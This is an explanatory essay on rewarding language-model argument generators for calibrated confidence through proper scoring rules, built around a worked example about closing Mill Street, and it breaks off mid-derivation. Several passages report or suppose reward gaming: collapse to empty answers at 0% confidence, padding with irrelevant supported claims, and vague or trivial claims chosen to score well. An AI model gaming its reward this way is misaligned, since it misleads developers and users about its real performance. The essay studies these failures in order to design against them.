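# Scoring the Confidence Stated in Machine-Written Arguments with Proper Scoring Rules

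## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

An argument generator is a language model that writes text giving reasons for or against a conclusion. Developers usually train such models on ratings of how good the text looks, given long before anyone can know whether its claims are true. Scoring the confidence stated in the text is an alternative, though so far it is mostly a proposal. The generator attaches probabilities to claims in its argument, the developer waits until events settle those claims, and a formula called a proper scoring rule converts each probability and outcome into a reward. The generator earns the highest average reward by stating its honest probability. The mathematics goes back to weather forecasting in 1950. The proposal responds to a complaint that people who argue confidently in public debate seldom face any consequences when they turn out to be wrong.

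Suppose that a town will close its Mill Street to cars in March, and that a shopkeeper asks a model whether to renew a lease there. The model might write:

> Renew the lease. Once the cars are gone, more people will come to Mill Street, and the car park round the corner will cope easily.

Or it might write:

> Renewing the lease looks like the better choice. The town's pedestrian counter will record more visits to Mill Street in the year after the closure than in the year before (70%). The Station Road car park will be full on fewer than ten Saturdays in that year (60%).

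Someone who rates the two texts on the day they appear has no pedestrian counts to look at. The first text is shorter and gives firm advice, and a rater may well prefer it. (The instructions used in *RewardExplainer* (2026), a method for explaining such preferences, list confidence among the features that may attract reward without a matching gain in substance, though only as a suspicion to check.)

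A year later, the counter shows whether the first claim was true. The assertive text deserves the better mark on that claim if visits have gone up, but it was badly wrong if they have gone down. A single result is weak evidence either way, because a claim that deserves 70% confidence still turns out false three times in ten. Over many such claims, however, the writer who always says "will" is wrong three times in ten and sounds equally sure every time, so the second text does better on average. Later outcomes can't be used to score the remark that the car park will "cope easily", because nobody has said what coping would mean.

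### Ratings, correct answers and confidence

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several texts in reply to the same prompt, a program gives each text a numerical reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes the texts with higher rewards more likely. What the model learns depends on how the program determines the reward.

For open-ended writing, the reward mostly comes from people. Raters give a whole text one overall score or pick the better of two texts; either counts as a quality rating. Training needs far more ratings than people can supply, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings and use its predictions as the reward. Research on debating models often uses a similar measure. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), two models read a text and defend opposite answers to a question about it, and a judge model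 that sees only their debate picks an answer. A debater's win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks its answer. The debaters swap sides, so each defends the wrong answer half the time, and a win for the wrong answer counts as much as a win for the right one.

When a question has a known answer, developers can instead use a correctness reward, which is 1 if the model's answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out that this gives a lucky guess the same reward as a well-founded answer, and an admission of ignorance the same reward as a mistake. The model therefore loses nothing by guessing, or by sounding certain when it guesses.

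*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) observes that the other common stages of training, learning to predict the next word of existing text and tuning on people's preferences, also do not require the probability a model states for an answer to match how often the answer is right. A developer who wants them to match has to build that into the reward.

### Calibration and proper scoring rules

A generator is calibrated if about 70% of the claims it gives 70% confidence are true, and likewise at every other level of confidence. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, an evaluator sorts the claims into groups of similar confidence (Damani and colleagues use ten), finds the gap in each group between the average stated confidence and the share of true claims, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a generator gives 90% confidence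 to 60 claims, of which 45 are true, and 60% confidence to another 40, of which 24 are true. The gap is 0.15 in the first group and zero in the second, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

ECE would make a poor reward on its own. If half of all claims of some kind come true, a generator can assign 50% to every one of them and reach an ECE of zero without distinguishing likely claims from unlikely ones. ECE also measures calibration across a collection of claims, whereas reinforcement learning needs a reward for each text.

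A scoring rule supplies such a number. It takes the stated confidence, q, and the outcome, a, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and returns a reward. The true probability, p, is the chance that the claim is true given what the generator could know. The rule is proper if no stated confidence earns a higher expected reward than q = p, and strictly proper if every other stated confidence earns a lower one. The expected reward is the average over many claims with the same p.

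The best-known case is the Brier reward, −(q − a)², the squared error with a minus sign. The claim is true with probability p, which gives −(1 − q)², and false with probability 1 − p, which gives −q². Hence:

Expected reward = −p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

= −(q − p)² − p(1 − p)

The last term does not contain q, and −(q − p)² is highest, at zero, only when q = p.

For the claim about visits to Mill Street, take p to be 0.7 and read the assertive "will" as 95%.

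| Stated confidence | Brier reward if true | Brier reward if false | Expected Brier reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.70 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| 0.95 | −0.0025 | −0.9025 | −0.2725 |
| 1.00 | 0 | −1 | −0.30 |

Stating 95% gains a little in seven cases out of ten and loses a lot in the other three. Overall, it scores worse than stating 50%, which amounts to taking no view.

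Squaring the distance between q and a matters because the plain distance, though it looks like a sensible measure of error, would teach overstatement. For a claim with a 70% chance of being true, a penalty equal to the plain distance would give an average score of −0.42 for stating 0.7 and −0.30 for stating full certainty. The best policy for any claim more likely true than false would therefore be to claim certainty.

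The other standard choice is the log reward, which is the logarithm of the probability the generator gave to the actual outcome. It is also strictly proper. For the same claim, using natural logarithms, stating 0.7 earns −0.61 on average and stating 0.95 earns −0.93. The log reward differs from the Brier reward mainly at the extremes. A generator that gives zero probability to the actual outcome receives an infinitely bad log score, whereas the Brier reward never falls below −1.

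The effect on a real model can be large. Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions and state its confidence in each answer, using the correctness reward plus the Brier reward. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, its ECE was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the same model trained on correctness alone. Accuracy was nearly the same (62.1% and 63.0%, respectively). On six other sets of questions not used in training, ECE was 0.21 and 0.46, so the improvement carried over but substantial miscalibration remained. A program can check these short answers against an answer key, but an argument contains several claims of different kinds, and there is usually no answer key for them.

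### From weather forecasts to policy debate

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) addressed a practical problem at the United States Weather Bureau. When superiors graded forecasters by an arbitrary score, the forecasters could find it easier to study the scoring system than the weather, and would then forecast something other than what they expected. Brier called this "hedging" or "playing the system". ("Hedging" here does not mean adding words like "perhaps".) Brier proposed letting forecasters state probabilities and grading them by squared error. Brier's version adds the errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible, twice the modern range.

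One of Brier's examples shows that the score measures more than calibration. Over ten actual forecasts, rain fell three times and the forecaster scored 0.19. Giving rain a 30% chance every day would have been perfectly calibrated over those ten days but would have scored a worse 0.42. The forecaster did better by telling wet days from dry ones. Brier also reported some early criticism from within the Bureau. He attributed part of it to disillusionment, because the method had shown how seldom forecasters could predict rain with much confidence.

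The psychologist Philip Tetlock did the most to extend scoring from weather forecasts to arguments. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) describe policy debates as clashes of predictions for which nobody can be held to account. Someone who says that an outcome "might happen" may mean a probability of 0.1 or of 0.9. If the prediction fails, they can say that the outcome almost happened or that it still will. The remedy was the tournament, in which people assign probabilities to the answers to precisely worded questions and the organisers compute Brier scores once the answers are known. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017) made the case for tournaments in *Science*, in *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments*.

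Good evidence supports the part of this argument that concerns numbers. *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a workshop whose participants translated "fair chance" into percentages ranging from 15% to 75%. An adviser had used the phrase about the prospects of the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion. Exact percentages can also carry information that verbal expressions lose. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to the coarse steps that common verbal expressions allow, including the expressions recommended to intelligence analysts, and accuracy consistently fell. This is evidence against the objection that exact percentages only add false precision to judgements that are vague by nature.

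Whether scoring changes how people argue is less clear. Tetlock and colleagues drew on a forecasting tournament that the American intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2013, with more than 200 questions and five competing research programmes. Forecasters in the winning programme, the Good Judgment Project, showed about as little overconfidence as weather forecasters do. Tetlock and colleagues conjectured that people in polarised debates would likewise "learn to make more circumspect claims" once they had to compete in this way. The project randomly assigned its forecasters to different kinds of training and teamwork, but it scored all of them, so comparing its groups cannot isolate the effect of scoring.

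Barbara Mellers, Tetlock and Hal Arkes later examined whether tournament participants became more moderate in their politics, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018). Good Authority, a political science site, reports that participants with strong views at either end did moderate them once accuracy alone decided their grade. But participants answered questions that somebody else had written, and the tournaments did not grade the claims in anyone's own essays.

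### The proposal for language models

Two obstacles kept forecasting tournaments on the margins of public debate. Good questions take work to write and settle, and professionals with a reputation to lose have little reason to take part. Tetlock had to promise anonymity to the 284 experts in an earlier study. Both obstacles are smaller for language models. Lukas Finnveden made a version of this point in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Developers already measure models numerically, so asking a model for probabilities and grading them would not require much change in culture.

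Finnveden's main practical suggestion was to have models write forecasting questions in bulk and other models resolve them later from the news. The essay also suggests using forecasts of events one to twelve months ahead to compare kinds of reasoning. Researchers could instruct different systems to reason in different ways, see which ways lead to better forecasts, and teach models to use those. The lessons might then guide judgement about events years away, for which there are no outcomes to train on. Finnveden wanted lessons that people can understand, such as whether arguments from analogy tend to work, because there would be no reason to trust an opaque method on the longer-range questions.

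The same essay discusses how good a model is at persuading people of true things compared with how good it is at persuading people of anything. This is close to what scoring arguments is meant to measure. Finnveden notes that, in practice, persuasion in general is easier to measure than persuasion of something true. A quality rating or a debate win rate measures persuasion in general.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, Lizka Vaintrob and Oly Sourbut came closer to a specification in Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025). They proposed public benchmarks of "epistemic virtue" for AI systems. One measure would apply proper scoring rules to a model's probability statements, across many subjects and degrees of ambiguity. Another would penalise hedging that hides what the writer is committed to. In "pedantic mode", a program would extract every claim that a careful reader could reasonably attribute to the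 model and check each against sources, with a penalty for statements that can be read as false. In the assertive text about Mill Street, this check would catch the claim that the car park copes easily.

Alongside the benchmarks, the authors proposed a tracker for public figures that would collect a person's past statements, sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises, and compare them with what happened. For vague claims, they suggested averaging over the plausible readings. They noted that people might game such a record by deleting old statements or by saying nothing interesting. For the second problem, they tentatively suggested keeping a separate count of who makes interesting claims. A text generator could exploit the same weakness by writing only near-certainties that everyone already accepts, which would give it a Brier reward close to zero, the maximum.

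These designs are for grading finished models and pundits. The authors note that people who want to train better systems need measures to train against, but they do not describe a training run. Their benchmarks are also at an early stage. *epistemic-bench*, an open project with similar measures, labels its scores for leading models "demo", so they count as a mock-up rather than evidence about the models.

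The most serious reservation comes from Forethought's own *AI for AI for Epistemics* (April 2026). In it, Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden separate work that has a usable ground truth, such as forecasting, from conceptual work, where it is hard to say what makes a clarification clarifying and not merely satisfying. They warn that in conceptual work, training that rewards what people find helpful could easily favour persuasiveness over truth. Arguments usually mix the two kinds of work. A proper scoring rule can reward honest confidence in the prediction about pedestrian counts, but not in the judgement that this prediction outweighs the risks of a new lease, because that judgement has no ground truth to score against.

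### What researchers have tried, and the steps of the job

No published experiment appears to train an argument generator by having it state confidence in its own argument's claims and basing the reward on later outcomes, though the parts exist separately. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports training on yes-or-no questions about news events 7 to 90 days ahead, with each of five strictly proper rules in turn as the reward. This matches the proposal except that the model produces a forecast instead of an argument. *RL-ARC* (2026) is a little closer to argument because it uses confidence stated during the reasoning as well as in the final answer. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), a model first writes a rationale, and the reward is a proper score of the probabilities it then holds for the possible answers. Other work, on longer texts, scores the forecasts a reader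 makes after reading them.

*Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, by Freedman, Dejl and colleagues at Imperial College London (2026), reports the closest experiment with arguments themselves. A generator writes arguments for and against a claim. A second component gives each argument a strength between 0 and 1, and a fixed formula combines these into a strength for the claim. The verdict is "true" above two thirds, "false" below one third, and "uncertain" in between. The researchers trained the generator by reinforcement learning on 1,000 labelled claims. It received the full reward when the claim's strength fell in the correct band, and a steadily smaller one the further the strength fell outside it.

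The gains from training the generator were modest. Accuracy on one test set rose from 0.585 to 0.591, which is four or five claims out of 750. On a second set, of 1,746 real-world claims, accuracy averaged over the three verdicts rose from 0.406 to 0.426. The experiment shows that the correctness of a verdict can serve as a training signal for the arguments behind it, though so far a weak one. It does not test the proposal, because the generator states no confidence, the labels existed beforehand, and the reward is not a proper score. For a claim that must be either true or false, the expected reward peaks at a strength of two thirds whether the chance of truth is 55% or 95%, so the training does not reward distinguishing the two.

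In rough outline, the full procedure would begin with the generator writing its argument and putting a probability on each claim that someone could later check. The developer names in advance the source and date that will settle each claim, such as the town's pedestrian counts one year after the closure. The moment a claim is settled is its resolution. "Renewing the lease looks like the better choice" has no resolution, so it is not scored. The developer then chooses a scoring rule and decides whether to compare the generator with a baseline, b, which is a probability for the same claim from a source that the generator cannot influence, such as a crowd of forecasters. For a long text or a debate, the developer also chooses whether to score the writer's confidence, sentence by sentence, or the confidence of a reader who has finished the text. The developer then obtains the outcomes, either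 by waiting or by using events that have already happened but that the model has not seen. Because a well-calibrated text may still be useless to the shopkeeper, the developer adds a quality rating to the score and updates the generator on the sum. Finally, an evaluator takes new claims and checks whether those given 70% come true about 70% of the time, and whether the arguments still make definite claims about anything a reader would want to know.

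## Turning an argument into claims that can be settled

A scoring rule only works on claims that will turn out true or false, and few sentences in an ordinary argument can be scored as written. The developer has to split the text into separate claims, set aside those that no record could settle, and reword the rest precisely enough that two people who check the same record will reach the same verdict.

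### One argument, claim by claim

Suppose that the council has yet to vote on closing Mill Street, and that a councillor asks a model for the case in favour. The model writes:

> The council should close Mill Street to cars. More than 9,000 vehicles used the street on an average weekday last year, and most of them were only passing through. Traffic is the main reason shoppers have deserted the street. Once the cars are gone, visits will rise considerably and the empty shops will fill again. The Station Road car park will cope easily. If the council moves the bus stop to the north end, older residents will hardly notice the change. Drivers will need a few more minutes to cross the town, but a safe and pleasant street matters more than their convenience. Other towns that have done this have not regretted it, and ours has waited long enough.

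These 121 words make twelve claims. The table sorts them and gives, where there is one, a version that the developer could settle. (Like the town, its records are imaginary.)

| Claim | Kind | Version that can be settled |
|---|---|---|
| The council should close the street | Policy proposal | None |
| More than 9,000 vehicles used it on an average weekday | Checkable fact | The council's traffic count for last year shows a weekday average above 9,000 |
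| Most were only passing through | Checkable fact | In the council's number-plate survey last October, more than half of the vehicles left the street within five minutes |
| Traffic is the main reason why shoppers have deserted the street | Causal claim | None |
| Visits will rise considerably | Prediction | The pedestrian counter will record at least 10% more visits in the year after the closure than in the year before |
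| The empty shops will fill up again | Prediction | A year after the closure, the council's business register will list at most half as many empty shops as on the day it began |
| The car park will cope easily | Prediction | The car park's own log will show it full on fewer than ten Saturdays in that year |
| If the bus stop moves, older residents will hardly notice | Conditional claim | If the stop moves before the closure, passengers with senior passes will board there at least 90% as often in that year as in the year before |
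| Drivers will need a few more minutes | Prediction | The council's sensors will show an average 5 pm journey across town at most five minutes longer in that year |
| A pleasant street matters more than drivers' convenience | Value judgement | None |
| Other towns have not regretted it | Checkable fact | Of the towns on the transport ministry's current list of closed high streets, fewer than one in ten have reopened theirs |
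| Ours has waited long enough | Value judgement | None |

Every version in the right-hand column has a source, a date or period, and a threshold. Choosing the threshold takes the most judgement, because "considerably" might mean 3% or 30%, and a generator that reports its actual confidence would give those two claims very different probabilities. The source also needs a fallback. If the pedestrian counter breaks down in July, the developer needs a rule, written in advance, for whether to use the remaining months or drop the claim.

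Rewording a claim can also change its meaning. A town may regret closing its high street but keep it closed because reopening would cost money. The share of reopened streets is therefore only a proxy for regret, and the score applies to the proxy.

The causal claim has no version that can be settled well. A survey could establish the reasons shoppers give for staying away, but they may be wrong about those reasons. A rise in the visitor count would not settle it either, since a warm summer might be the cause. Comparing Mill Street with Bridge Street, a similar street that keeps its traffic, would come closer. The claim would then be that visits to Mill Street will grow by at least ten percentage points more than visits to Bridge Street. That claim is worth adding, but it concerns the effect of the closure and leaves open why shoppers left.

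The argument also contains more conditional claims than the table shows. All four predictions assume that the council closes the street, and if it votes against the closure, none of them will resolve.

Eight of the twelve claims can therefore be scored. The other four, which take up 36 of the 121 words (30%), include the recommendation and the value judgement on which it rests, so a generator could be perfectly calibrated on the eight scored claims and still give the councillor bad advice.

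### How much of a real argument is checkable

The Mill Street example is easier to check than many arguments, because the town keeps records of almost everything. Park and Cardie (2014), in *Identifying Appropriate Support for Propositions in Online User Comments*, sorted 8,770 propositions from public comments on proposed American regulations. About 70% were unverifiable, meaning that no objective evidence could prove them. Another 14% reported the writer's own experience, and only 15% could be checked against public evidence. The share of checkable claims was similar in a later set of comments on debt collection. In Park and Cardie's *A Corpus of eRulemaking User Comments for Measuring Evaluability of Arguments*, 16% of 4,931 units were publicly checkable facts, 44% were value judgements and 17% were policy proposals.

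Scoring claims on later outcomes could cover more of them than this. Both studies considered only evidence that might exist when the writer made the claim, so almost all predictions fell outside the checkable class. One example of an unverifiable proposition is "Banning peanuts will reduce deaths". A developer could add a source, a date and a threshold to that sentence and score it a few years later. Neither study counted predictions separately, so we can't tell from them how many more claims could be scored by waiting.

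The 2014 study counted "food allergies are rare" as verifiable because the measure is clear, even though the threshold is missing. A claim can't be scored without a threshold, so someone has to supply one, as in the study's own sharper version, which puts the share of people with food allergies below 20%.

People sometimes disagree about how to sort propositions. Many disagreements in the 2014 study were over sentences like "Airlines have to provide compensation for both fees and lost bags", which could state the law or an opinion. The best automatic classifier of the time found 55% of the publicly checkable propositions, and half of the propositions it labelled that way were not publicly checkable.

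Researchers now use language models to classify claims. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), a study of persuasion, uses a model to label the main claim of each online post as a claim of fact, value or policy. To score an argument, a developer would need a label for every claim, because a post that defends a policy usually relies on factual claims too.

The instructions may need changing too. A checklist in *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) accepts claims of the form "if X were to happen, then Y would occur" but rejects unconditional speculation about the future. That makes sense for checking text today, but the preference should be nearly the reverse for scoring on later outcomes, because an unconditional prediction with a date resolves on that date, while a conditional one may never resolve.

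### Splitting and checking by machine

Methods for automatically splitting text into claims and checking them were developed for factual text. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) split machine-written biographies into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and measured the share that Wikipedia supported. For ChatGPT, the share was 58%. Checking whole sentences would have been too coarse, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. An automated version estimated the overall share with an error of less than 2%. Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected facts cancel out in that average, but not when each claim is rewarded separately.

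Min and colleagues chose biographies because their method assumes that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Policy arguments often violate all three assumptions. *VERISCORE* (2024) extended the approach to other kinds of text by extracting only verifiable claims. It ignores advice and opinion, so it would skip the recommendation to close Mill Street.

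Splitting factual text into claims now works well. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors compared 410 extracted claims with the original texts. One claim misstated its text and another 13 made no sense on their own. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) tested Claimify on answers from Microsoft's Copilot. This method first discards sentences with nothing to check, then resolves ambiguous wording, and then splits what remains into claims. About 99% of the extracted claims followed from the text, and Claimify agreed with human annotators on whether a sentence contained anything to check in 92% of cases. But these were informative answers, in which 63% of sentences contained a factual claim. In the comments on American regulations, only 30% of propositions were verifiable,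 even counting those about personal experience.

Loss of context is harder to avoid. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a claim that John Smith supports government regulations, taken from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. A fact-checker might find Smith opposing regulation in health care and call the claim false. To measure the problem, Metropolitansky and Larson restored the missing context and checked both versions by web search. The verdict changed for about 12% of Claimify's claims. For another 8%, both versions passed, but the evidence for the shorter one did not support the fuller one.

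Claims can be split too finely. As Metropolitansky and Larson point out, a claim that California and New York banned plastic bags can be cut down as far as "California exists", and a generator could collect easy rewards from such fragments. Splitting can also make checking less accurate. *AtomCite* (2026) reports tests in which a model judged whether a cited page supported a claim. Accuracy fell by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points when the model judged each part separately and every part had to pass. The model accepted only 52–62% of supported multi-part claims this way, compared with 89–92% when it judged each claim as a whole. Because every part must pass, a checker that accepts each true part 85% of the time, independently, accepts a true four-part claim only 52% of the time. The model did catch slightly fewer errors when judging whole claims, about 97% instead of 98%.

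Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ElementCheck*, drew a similar conclusion and checked a sentence's parts separately only when the sentence was complex. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported and on unsupported sentences, so guessing scores 50%. Across three benchmarks, their method averaged 65–70%, depending on the model behind it, and earlier checkers averaged 53–65%. A newer model did not always help, since *VERISCORE* reached 64.5% with GPT-4o-mini and 63.7% with GPT-5.1. Wang and colleagues add that checking sentence by sentence only partly deals with broader causal inference, which is common in arguments.

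Studies even disagree about whether checkers tend to wrongly accept claims or wrongly reject them. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that checkers with web search passed between 36% and 66% of unsupported claims as supported, with *VERISCORE* passing about half. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found the opposite weakness in *VERISCORE*. Two of them labelled 300 claims by hand, and where they agreed, *VERISCORE* was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. One reason is that *VERISCORE* gives a true claim the same label as a false one if its search finds no support.

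Such errors would distort the stated confidence, because a proper scoring rule rewards stating the probability that the claim will be recorded as true. If a claim has a true probability of 0.7, a checker that accepts 95% of true claims and 50% of false ones will record it as true with probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815, so the generator scores best by stating 82%. With a checker that accepts 73% of true claims and 4% of false ones, roughly the pattern in the hand-labelled sample, that probability is 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.523. The generator would learn to overstate its confidence in the first case and understate it in the second. This is a good reason to settle claims from a named record, such as the pedestrian counter, rather than with a general-purpose fact-checker.

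Automatic claim extraction can give different results on the same text, which is a good reason to have the generator list its own claims as it writes. Amatya and colleagues ran *VERISCORE* twice on the same texts and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them, so a reward based on extracted claims would vary even for the same text. If the generator marks each claim and its probability in the text, the developer needs automatic extraction only to find claims that the generator left without a probability.

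### Vague claims

Some disagreements are about what a claim means, so replacing the automatic checker with people would not remove them. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking benchmarks, after a filter had removed statements that looked uncheckable. They judged 6.7% of the items mislabelled and 9.1% ambiguous. Some of the ambiguity was numerical, such as a claim of 1000 when the document gives 1000.3.

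Someone therefore has to fix the meaning of each claim, and should do so before anyone knows the outcome, because afterwards it is too easy to pick the reading that fits the outcome. The generator is the natural choice to do this, but it should put the definition in the argument itself, where the reader will see it. Otherwise, it could write that visits will rise "considerably" and define this in a separate file as one extra visitor. Alternatively, a second model could define the claim as an ordinary reader would understand it, without seeing the stated confidence.

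Metropolitansky and Larson's method discards a whole sentence unless a group of readers would probably agree on one interpretation of it. This is sensible in fact-checking but risky in training. The Brier reward is never above zero and a discarded claim incurs no penalty, so the generator would learn to be vague whenever it was unsure.

Forethought suggests averaging over the plausible readings but leaves open whether to average the outcomes or the rewards. Suppose the generator gives 80% to "the car park will cope easily". The developer gives a weight of 0.8 to the reading "full on fewer than ten Saturdays" and 0.2 to "never full", and a year later only the first is true. Averaging the outcomes gives 0.8, so the Brier reward is −(0.8 − 0.8)² = 0, the best possible. Averaging the rewards gives 0.8 × (−0.04) + 0.2 × (−0.64) = −0.16, the same as an honest generator's expected reward for a precise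 claim with an 80% chance of being true. Averaging the rewards therefore gives vague wording no advantage, whereas averaging the outcomes would reward the generator for choosing words that turn out partly true whatever happens. Either way, someone must choose the weights and settle every reading, so for new text it is simpler to insist on precise claims.

Stated confidence can also be vague. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained a model to express confidence both in numbers ("I estimate a 30% chance of...") and in words ("I am certain that..."). Words work there because a reader turns the text into a probability forecast, and the score applies to that forecast. If the score applies to the claim itself, the developer has to assign a number to every phrase, and readers may understand the phrase quite differently, as the workshop participants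 did with "fair chance". Numbers are therefore safer for any claim that counts towards the reward.

### From the premises to the conclusion

A perfect score on every premise does not show that the conclusion follows from them. Suppose the government pays a grant to every town that meets three conditions, and a generator argues that one town will get it. The generator states three premises, each with its confidence: the closure will begin by 1 June (90%), the pedestrian counter will run for a full year without a fault (80%), and the counter will record more visits than in the year before (70%). The conclusion follows if all three premises are true, and the generator gives the conclusion 95%.

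If the premises are independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. If they are not independent, the probability is still between 0.4 and 0.7. It is at least 0.4 because the premises are false with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so the probability that at least one is false is no more than their sum, 0.6. It is at most 0.7 because that is the probability of the least likely premise.

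Confidence of 95% in the conclusion could still be justified, but only if the town were likely to get the grant even when a premise is false. If J is the probability that all the premises are true, the probability of getting the grant when at least one is false must be (0.95 − J) / (1 − J).

| How the premises are related | All three true (J) | Chance of the grant needed when a premise fails |
|---|---|---|
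| Failures never overlap | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Independent | 0.504 | 0.90 |
| Failures overlap as much as possible | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The argument describes no other way to get the grant, so it doesn't support figures like these. Yet all three premises may be perfectly calibrated. In this example, the developer can catch the overstatement by scoring the conclusion too. If the premises are independent and the town gets the grant only when all three are true, stating 95% earns an average Brier reward of −0.45, compared with −0.25 for stating the accurate 50%. But "the council should close Mill Street" has no outcome to score against, so a generator could overstate its confidence in that claim every time without lowering its score.

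An argument can fail even when all its premises are certain and would score well. Its conclusion may not follow from them. Traffic on Mill Street may be heavy and shoppers may have left, but they may have left because a supermarket opened on the ring road. An argument can also mislead by omission, for example by mentioning the empty shops but not that the largest closed when its owner retired.

Rewards for factual accuracy have already shown a related weakness. Amatya and colleagues retrained models with five published methods for improving factual accuracy. One method rewarded any claim that the evidence supported, whether or not it answered the question. The model trained with that method included supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of its biographies, and the reward rose with the number of these claims.

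Asking people to grade the reasoning instead would add its own noise. Annotators of the debt-collection comments agreed less on which statement supported which (0.44) than on what kind of statement each one was (0.65), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

A partial remedy is to have the generator output two more probabilities: r, that the conclusion is true if all the premises are, and s, that it is true if at least one premise is false. Its confidence in the conclusion should then equal r × J + s × (1 − J). With independent premises, r = 1 and s = 0.1, this is 0.504 + 0.05, or about 55%, so the developer can reject the 95% without waiting for any outcome. The difference between r and s also shows how much the conclusion depends on the premises. If both are 95%, the conclusion may well be true, but the premises give it no support.

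The developer can use the Brier reward to score r when all the premises come true and s when they don't. Honest values earn the most in both cases, though if the premises are independent, each figure gets tested only about half the time. This method still requires a conclusion that can be settled as true or false. For the closure of Mill Street, the developer could substitute a prediction, such as that most residents will support the closure in the council's survey a year later. A good score would then show that the generator had judged the closure's popularity well, but not that it was right about whether the council should close the street.

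## Choosing the scoring rule and what to add to it

Once each claim has a fixed meaning, the developer must decide how to score the stated confidence. Under any strictly proper rule, the generator gets its best expected score on a claim it has already written by stating its actual confidence. The rules differ in how heavily they penalize each kind of error, but none of them rewards the generator for writing claims worth reading. The developer's additions to the rule therefore matter more than the choice of rule.

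### Three rules on three claims

The spherical reward is a third common choice, alongside the Brier and log rewards, and is also strictly proper. It is the probability given to the actual outcome divided by √(q² + (1 − q)²), so it runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose the generator gives 60% to the claim that the car park will be full on fewer than ten Saturdays, 80% to the claim that visits will rise by at least 10%, and 99% to the claim that drivers will need at most five more minutes.

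| Claim | Stated confidence | Brier, true / false | Log, true / false | Spherical, true / false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car park | 0.60 | −0.16 / −0.36 | −0.51 / −0.92 | 0.83 / 0.55 |
| Visits | 0.80 | −0.04 / −0.64 | −0.22 / −1.61 | 0.97 / 0.24 |
| Journey time | 0.99 | −0.0001 / −0.98 | −0.01 / −4.61 | 1.00 / 0.01 |

If the first two claims come true and the third does not, the generator's totals are −1.18 (Brier), −5.34 (log) and 1.81 (spherical). A rival that was mildly wrong on every claim, with 35%, 35% and 65%, would total −1.27, −3.15 and 1.42. The generator ranks higher under the Brier and spherical rewards, but the rival ranks higher under the log reward because of the generator's one miss at 99%. Honest probabilities maximise the expected reward under all three rules, but the rules can still produce different rankings once the outcomes are known.

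The same difference appears in how the rules penalize exaggeration. Adding nine percentage points to an honest 50% lowers the expected Brier reward by 0.008, and so does adding nine points to an honest 90%. Under the log reward, the loss is 0.016 at 50% and 0.144 at 90%, about nine times as much. Under the spherical reward, the loss is larger at 50% (0.011) than at 90% (0.005).

The log reward therefore suits arguments in which the gap between 90% and 99% matters to the reader, as it might for the safety of a bridge. But a single outcome, possibly one recorded wrongly, can outweigh everything else in the argument. Developers who use the log reward usually limit the loss by clipping the stated confidence, which means treating anything below some small value as that value. The spherical reward is the most lenient near certainty, so it is a poor fit for a generator whose main fault is overconfidence.

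### When the generator also chooses the claim

Tournament forecasters answer questions set by others, but an argument generator writes its own claims, and a proper rule alone gives it bad incentives for choosing them. If it honestly reports its confidence p, its expected Brier reward is −p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of zero both for claims certain to be true and for claims certain to be false.

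In question answering, the easiest way to reach that maximum is to give an answer that is sure to be wrong and state 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues took a model they had already trained for accuracy and kept training it with the Brier reward alone. Its accuracy fell to zero, and it gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) reports the same kind of collapse after training on confidence alone. When asked to find x, the model replied that it needed more context and put its confidence at 0.003.

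The remedy that Damani and colleagues propose, under the name RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), is to add the correctness reward of 1 for a right answer. Here p is the chance that the answer is right. At honest confidence, q = p, and so:

Expected reward = p − p(1 − p)² − (1 − p)p²

= p − p(1 − p)

= p²

Because p² rises with p, the likelier of two answers always scores higher on average. An answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average, and one with a 30% chance scores 0.09. The model therefore maximizes its expected score by giving the answer it considers most likely and stating its honest confidence.

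The log reward does not work in the same way. Adding it to the correctness reward gives:

Expected reward = p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

= p − H(p)

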